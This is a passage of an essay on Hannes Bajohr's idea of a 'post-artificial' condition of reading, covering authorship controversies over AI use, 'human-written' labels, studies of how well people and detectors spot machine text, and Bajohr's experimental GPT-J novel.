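Sometimes readers know who the author is and still argue about the author's use of AI. In May 2026 the Polish novelist Olga Tokarczuk, a Nobel laureate, told a conference in Poznań that she often gives a language model an idea and asks it, "Darling, how could we develop this beautifully?", as Notes from Poland's *Polish Nobel literature laureate Tokarczuk sparks controversy after admitting using AI* (2026) reports. After an outcry she issued a statement, which Lit Hub's *Olga Tokarczuk has responded to the controversy* (2026) prints in full. She wrote that she uses AI only to check facts and speed up preliminary research, and added that "for several decades I have written alone". The argument continued into June and, according to Die Zeit's *Literatur und KI* (2026), extended to whether she should lose the Nobel Prize. Her critics were asking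 how much help an author may take, a question that Bajohr's first element, a human originator, leaves open.

### Ways of standing apart from machine writing

Bajohr names several ways in which literature might escape the post-artificial condition. One is a "boutique writing" sold as handmade, like goods on Etsy, perhaps with a label that guarantees human work. Such labels now exist. A book by the British novelist Sarah Hall was published in June 2025 with the stamp "Human Written", and the German children's publisher Loewe advertises its books as "guaranteed without AI". Franzen, who mentions both, compares the claim to the seal on organic food. Dancey-Downs reports in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that Britain's Society of Authors introduced a "Human Authored" logo for books in March 2026. The comparison with organic food makes these labels sound a little more reliable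 than they are, because inspectors check organic farms, whereas authors who use the logo vouch for their own work.

Bajohr mentions memoirs, personal essays and autofiction, in which a novelist plays with the difference between author and narrator, as genres that readers expect to come from a particular person. But Stoffel (2026), in *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist*, describes writing a memoir with AI, as a joke to get onto the television show *Survivor*, and winning a Benjamin Franklin Award from an association of independent publishers. A machine can write many of a memoir's sentences, but the book still needs a real life behind it and so, in Bense's terms, keeps its tie to a person and a world.

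Another escape is language that no model is likely to produce. Bajohr's extreme example is the artist Kristen Mueller, whose pages contain no letters, only the impression of lines and blocks of text. He enjoys the irony that people would then write Bense's "pure poetry", which is free of all meaning, while machines write text that makes plausible sense.

This route looks less safe than it did in 2024. A program can easily draw wordless blocks, and Bajohr acknowledges that developers might steer models towards less probable wording. In the Commonwealth dispute, Nazir's critics also took his strangest sentences as evidence of machine writing. An unexpected image can serve as proof that a person wrote the text only for readers who don't already associate odd images with machines.

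Writers can also show what the machine did. In *Selbstgespräche mit einer KI* ("Monologues with an AI"), Mattis Kuhn prints the code he used to train his language model, and even the training data, so that readers can partly separate his contribution from the program's. For *ReRites*, the poet David Jhave Johnston trained a model every night for a year and edited its output by hand the next morning, a process he calls "carving". It is always clear where the machine's work ended and his began. He collected the results in twelve heavy volumes, one for each month.

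The Bookseller's *New literary prize Prix Pascal launches in France* reports that the Prix Pascal, a new French award for fiction written with AI, requires entrants to disclose their tools and methods. Dancey-Downs finds the prize dispiriting and remarks on the strange reversal in which writers now have to prove that a machine did the work. Claims of machine authorship may be no more reliable than claims of human authorship. The artists behind @horse_ebooks, for example, passed off their own sentences as a bot's for about two years.

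### Experiments with hidden and labelled texts

Bajohr sees little value in studies that ask people to tell a machine's poem or picture from a human's. These studies apply Turing's test to art and come mostly from computer science, where researchers like to measure success with a number. They are based on the assumption that every text is either natural or artificial, a division he thinks is breaking down. He is more interested in when the difference stops mattering.

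*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) describes one experiment of the kind Bajohr dislikes and one that comes closer to his question. In the first, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. They identified the origin correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the second, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. The researchers told some of them that a human had written the poems, told others that a machine had, and told the rest nothing. The machine's poems scored better on most qualities, but readers gave lower ratings when they believed a poem came from a machine.

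Expert readers are harder to please with machine writing, but they sometimes prefer it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared trained writers with AI models at imitating fifty award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. A panel of 159 experts and ordinary readers judged the passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its versions for both closeness to the author's style and quality, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference.

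Bajohr could accept all of these preferences, since he never said that post-artificial texts must be bad. The effect of the label is more awkward for him. Keeping the poem the same and changing only what readers believe about its origin tests whether the origin matters to them, which is the question he wanted researchers to ask. Readers who had lost interest in the origin would give the same rating under either label, but the readers in the poetry experiment gave different ratings.

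The test can show that people mind when a text is labelled as machine-written, but not whether they would have wondered who wrote it without the label. Somebody browsing for a holiday novel might not look for that information at all.

What people do may also differ from how they rate a text. In *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Abel 2025), more than 650 Americans read the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of them knew this, and the researchers told the others that Brown had written it. Those who knew rated the story as more predictable, less authentic and less evocative. Yet they gave up as much of their payment and time as the others to read the ending. Afterwards, almost 40% of all participants said they would have paid less for a story by a machine. Wanting to know how the story ends was apparently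 enough to keep them reading, and genre fiction relies on that curiosity more than prize fiction does.

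## A blog post of unknown origin, and Bajohr's later view that doubt stays

In the experiments with labelled poems and stories, the researchers knew where each text came from, but someone who finds a page online usually has nobody to ask. Bajohr has written twice about one such page, a blog post about a joke in an old comic strip. In these later texts, he no longer says that readers' doubt must end.

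### "They pay me in woims"

In a 1978 panel of Ernie Bushmiller's comic strip *Nancy*, a boy called Sluggo has a new job at a fishing shop. He holds up a cup of bait and says, in a thick Bronx accent, "They pay me in woims." The whole joke is that he means worms. The panel became a minor meme in 2022. Bajohr recounts in *Surface Reading LLMs* (2025) that Mags Colvett, a user of the social network Bluesky, went looking for it in December 2023 and found a blog post called "They Pay Me in Woims: The Truth about This Bizarre Form of Payment".

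The post speculated at length about what woims might be, but never mentioned "worms". It suggested that the word might relate to work–life balance, be a private joke on Reddit, or come from swapping the sounds in "warm coins". It also cited Umberto Eco on ambiguity to suggest that readers could understand woims through their own struggles with work and identity.

Bajohr calls this "referential drift". A word loses its connection to the thing it refers to, and the text accumulates possible meanings without settling on one. The post keeps up a knowledgeable tone by talking about meaning in general, but it doesn't help readers understand the joke if they didn't already get it.

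He offers two explanations. One is technical. Language models break text into pieces called tokens and represent each token by a long list of numbers, based on the words it tends to appear with. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, "worms" is a single token, but "woims" splits into "wo" and "ims". An English speaker would say "woims" aloud and hear "worms", but the model has to rely mostly on the surrounding words, which show little more than that woims are something people can be paid in. Its training data contain plenty of prose about ambiguity and interpretation, so it continues in that style.

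The economic explanation is that the websites publishing such posts make their money from advertising. A longer page holds more search terms, keeps people scrolling and shows them more advertisements, so a post that never solves the riddle would earn more than one that solves it in the first line.

Neither explanation shows that a machine wrote the post. Bajohr says that almost any current model would connect "woims" with "worms", and even GPT-3 probably would have. If models that split the word in two can still decode it, the split cannot be the whole reason for the mistake. The economic explanation fits a badly paid human writer equally well, and Bajohr notes that companies had people write this kind of filler long before language models could.

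In 2025 Bajohr admits that he does not know which model wrote the post, if one did, or how much anyone edited it. Somebody has since replaced the original text with a new version that is no more coherent. His suspicion that a model wrote the post rests "largely on stylistic recognition alone". Yet in *Probabilistische Intuition* ("probabilistic intuition"), an essay in the September 2026 issue of the magazine *Merkur*, he introduces the same post as wholly or largely the work of a language model. He also dates it to 2023, though he gave 2022 in the earlier paper. The later date makes machine authorship more likely, because ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022, but doesn't prove it.

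Readers on Reddit discussed the post too. According to Bajohr, one began to wonder whether the comic panel was real or also generated by AI.

### From an end to doubt to a new standard

In 2024 Bajohr expected readers' doubt to end in indifference, and he used "post-artificial" mainly for that outcome. In *Cohesion Without Coherence* (Bajohr, 2024), an essay on AI and narrative, he wrote that for texts such as weather reports the question of origin might become so unimportant "that it will not even arise anymore". He said we would be dealing with post-artificial texts only at that point.

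A year later he used the word for the doubt itself. Once machines can mass-produce text that sounds human, Bajohr writes, "doubt becomes a permanent hermeneutic situation", meaning a lasting condition under which people read and interpret. He cites his 2024 article and says this is in line with it. He gives no reason for the change and does not seem to see it as a change.

In the *Merkur* essay, Bajohr speaks of the "doubtful dawn" of a post-artificial condition, in which readers can no longer assume that a human wrote an unknown text. He conservatively estimates that they had assumed this for about two hundred years, since the modern idea of authorship took hold. He says doubt about a text's origin is now beginning to become a new standard. He refers readers to his 2023 German essay for the post-artificial condition, again without mentioning any difference.

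One can partly reconcile the two positions. "Permanent doubt" might mean only that readers can never be certain, and people can remain uncertain about something without caring about it. But Bajohr also says that readers now search texts for signs of a machine, which indifferent readers would not bother to do. Suhrkamp's announcement of his planned book combines both ideas by claiming that constant suspicion makes the distinction between natural and artificial senseless and so ushers in a post-artificial era. In the announcement, suspicion leads to that era, whereas in 2026 Bajohr treats it as already part of the era.

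As a result, "post-artificial" now covers two opposite kinds of reader, those who check an email for dashes that might suggest a machine wrote it and those who would never think to check. It would be clearer to call the general uncertainty the post-artificial *condition* and to keep post-artificial *reading* for the indifference that may follow.

Bajohr's later view fits the dispute over the Commonwealth prize better. But with it he has to give up the most striking part of his original forecast, unless he still expects the doubt to fade. He may, since a standard that is only beginning to form could give way to another. If doubt is permanent, though, he can't keep his old argument that it must end because nobody can bear it.

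### Folk forensics

Bajohr calls readers' informal search for signs of machine writing "folk forensics". The signs he listed in 2025 were long dashes, bullet points and oddly timed punchlines. He compares this search to what the researcher Gabriele de Seta calls algorithmic folklore, the theories people make up about systems they cannot see into, such as the belief that a social network secretly hides their posts. His German term is *Laienforensik*, "lay forensics", and he describes people going through emails, student essays and text messages sceptically but without any real method.

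Tischer (2026), in *Wie man erkennt, ob ein Roman mit KI geschrieben wurde* ("How to tell whether a novel was written with AI"), reports that some editors also say they can recognise AI in novels without software, and asks what they go by and how reliable they are. Bajohr thinks literary scholars are hardly better at this than anyone else.

He connects the habit with what the American critic Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick called "paranoid reading" in the 1990s, a style of criticism that always looks for a truer meaning hidden behind the obvious one. Bajohr says that this has now become a mass phenomenon. The comparison captures the mood well, but readers who count dashes have a different suspicion, that nobody meant anything by the text.

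Readers who practice folk forensics can miss machine-written texts or wrongly accuse human writers of using a machine. Bajohr thinks the combination of these mistakes makes the doubt so unsettling. Readers have trouble learning from the texts they miss because they rarely find out about them. Bajohr points out that for every text a reader confidently identifies as generated, an unknown number have slipped past, so readers judge machine writing by its clumsiest examples and overestimate their ability to spot it. False accusations are more visible because the accused can protest, but an innocent writer may have no way to prove that they didn't use a machine.

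Bajohr remarks drily that it was not scholars of German literature who exposed two prominent cases in the German press. In June 2026 the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* relieved its former editor-in-chief, Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, of his duties because he had repeatedly used AI to write opinion pieces without saying so, according to taz's *Nicht kenntlich gemacht* (2026). Casdorff called it a "huge mistake", as von Eisenhart Rothe (2026) reports in *»Tagesspiegel« entbindet Editor-at-Large von Aufgaben*, and the paper took his texts offline, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Verstoß* (2026). Bajohr credits the paper's editors, who had noticed inconsistencies. Junge Freiheit's *Ex-Chefredakteur Casdorff hat nach KI-Text Schreibverbot im Tagesspiegel* (2026) instead mentions the plagiarism hunter Stefan Weber, who voiced a suspicion shortly before Casdorff admitted using AI, though both accounts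 may be right.

The other man, Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, published an AI-generated commentary in the company's newspaper *Die Welt* and labelled it as such, taz reports. Deutschlandfunk's *Döpfner verteidigt KI-Gebrauch in politischen Texten* (2026) adds that he defended using AI to write political texts. The label matters because readers particularly expect somebody to mean what an opinion piece says. Döpfner openly put his name to AI-generated text, while Casdorff let readers assume that the words were his own. The comparison is imperfect, because Döpfner runs the company that publishes the paper.

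### How well people and software recognise machine text

Some people are very good at folk forensics. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid people to read 300 English non-fiction articles, decide whether a human or a machine had written each one, and explain why. The machine-written articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and OpenAI's o1. Readers who often used language models for their own writing did very well without any special training. When five of them voted on each article, the majority was wrong about one of the 300. The five did better than most of the detection programs the researchers tried, even when the researchers had disguised the machine's articles by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human. They looked for words that models overuse, but also considered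 formality, originality and clarity.

The best software also detects machine writing well. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open-source program on texts of different kinds and lengths. Pangram, the detector that critics later used on the Commonwealth stories, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse. It was also the only one that could limit false positives to 0.5% of human texts without becoming less accurate overall.

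These results need some caution because both studies used models that are now more than a year old. Reliability also matters more as people increasingly rely on programs such as Pangram, which is why Spada (2026) raised the question again in June 2026 in *KI-Erkennungssoftware*. Even a low error rate can hurt many people. If all 7,806 entries for the Commonwealth prize had come from honest writers, a detector that was wrong about 0.5% of them would have accused 39.

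Detectors are also much worse at spotting text from a model trained to write like a particular author. In the experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, the best detectors flagged 97% of the imitations by models without such training, but only 3% of those by models with it. So a detector may catch someone who pastes in ChatGPT's first answer but miss someone who takes the trouble to train a model.

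Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the premise of Bajohr's 2025 paper, that models write text "virtually indistinguishable" from a human's. In a footnote, he cites Russell and colleagues as an example of people developing a feeling for machine text without a research programme, but he does not mention how accurate their readers were. If five people can do so well, ordinary machine text was still quite distinguishable in 2025, at least for people with the right experience.

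Good detection would weaken his 2024 claim that no technical check can remove the doubt. Readers could keep assuming that humans wrote most texts and run a detector when something seemed odd, much as they look up a suspicious telephone number. They wouldn't have to become indifferent or live with doubt as their normal state.

This would work best for texts that are wholly human or wholly machine-made. It would help less with mixed texts, and it would not show whether the person who sent a generated letter agrees with it. Good average performance also does not settle a particular dispute, such as the one over Nazir's story.

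### Learning a model's style from its outputs

Bajohr wants readers to develop a "probabilistic intuition", a feeling for what a model tends to write, by reading a lot of its output rather than hunting for dashes. The media scholars Fabian Offert and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal criticise colleagues for judging a whole system by one striking answer, which is like judging whether a die is fair from a single throw. They prefer tests on large samples. Bajohr agrees that one output is too few, but thinks readers can also learn something by reading many attentively. He says surfers learn to anticipate waves without solving the equations of fluid dynamics, although the equations explain things that surfing does not.

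Such readers learn to recognise style, by which Bajohr means the family resemblance among texts that a model produces under the same settings. No list of features fully captures it. Bajohr acknowledges that the wording of a prompt can change how a model writes, so it may make little sense to speak of *the* style of a model. Being familiar with how ChatGPT usually writes may not help once someone has asked it to write differently.

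The method also requires samples that really come from a machine, so the "woims" post will not do. Bajohr instead uses his own novel, *(Berlin, Miami)*, because he knows how he made it. He explains in *Cohesion Without Coherence* that he took GPT-J, a fairly small open model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on four recent German novels, including Juan S. Guse's *Miami Punk* and Berit Glanz's *Pixeltänzer*. He mostly let the model continue its own sentences and stepped in, often with a single word, when a thread was about to disappear.

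He wanted to test a claim by the literary scholar Angus Fletcher, who argues that computers cannot tell stories. A story depends on causes, and Fletcher holds that a computer only registers that things occur together, so it could connect smoke with fire but could not tell which causes the other.

Bajohr describes the result with two terms from linguistics. Cohesion connects sentences through their wording, such as a recurring name or phrase, while coherence connects them through meaning. In a conventional story the two work together, and one event leads to the next with a "therefore". His novel has too much cohesion and too little coherence. Its sentences run smoothly and its characters keep coming back, among them a creature called the Jawling (*Kieferling*), which the text describes as "rooted in strength" but too vaguely for anyone to draw. Sinister "Life Viruses" overcome Miami, but motives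 remain obscure and events contradict one another.

Bajohr calls this "surface narration", a text that sounds like a story but lacks a consistent chain of causes. Fletcher would presumably see this as support for his view. Bajohr replies that readers fill gaps in every story, and that as they get used to this one, they start to find connections in it. One can't tell from how the program works alone whether people will read its output as a story.

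We can learn little about current models from the experiment. GPT-J was small even in 2023, and newer systems write whole novels that people buy. Bajohr himself says that any intuition readers gain from the book applies only to this text and this model. But the experiment does suggest why the readers in the study by Russell and colleagues did so well. People who use ChatGPT every day have read thousands of sentences they know came from a machine, because they asked for them. Someone who sees machine text only unlabelled, on websites like the one with the woims, seldom learns whether they guessed its origin correctly.

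Bajohr first thought the model had invented the word "Kieferling" and the name of its companion, "Teichenkopf" (Pondhead). He later learned that the first is also a name for a mushroom and the second is the name of a 499-metre hill, and he cannot say for certain whether the model made them up or they were in its training data. His readers know even less, because they cannot check which sentences came from the model, from his prompts or from the editor who corrected the manuscript. They have to trust the afterword, in which he explains how he made the book.
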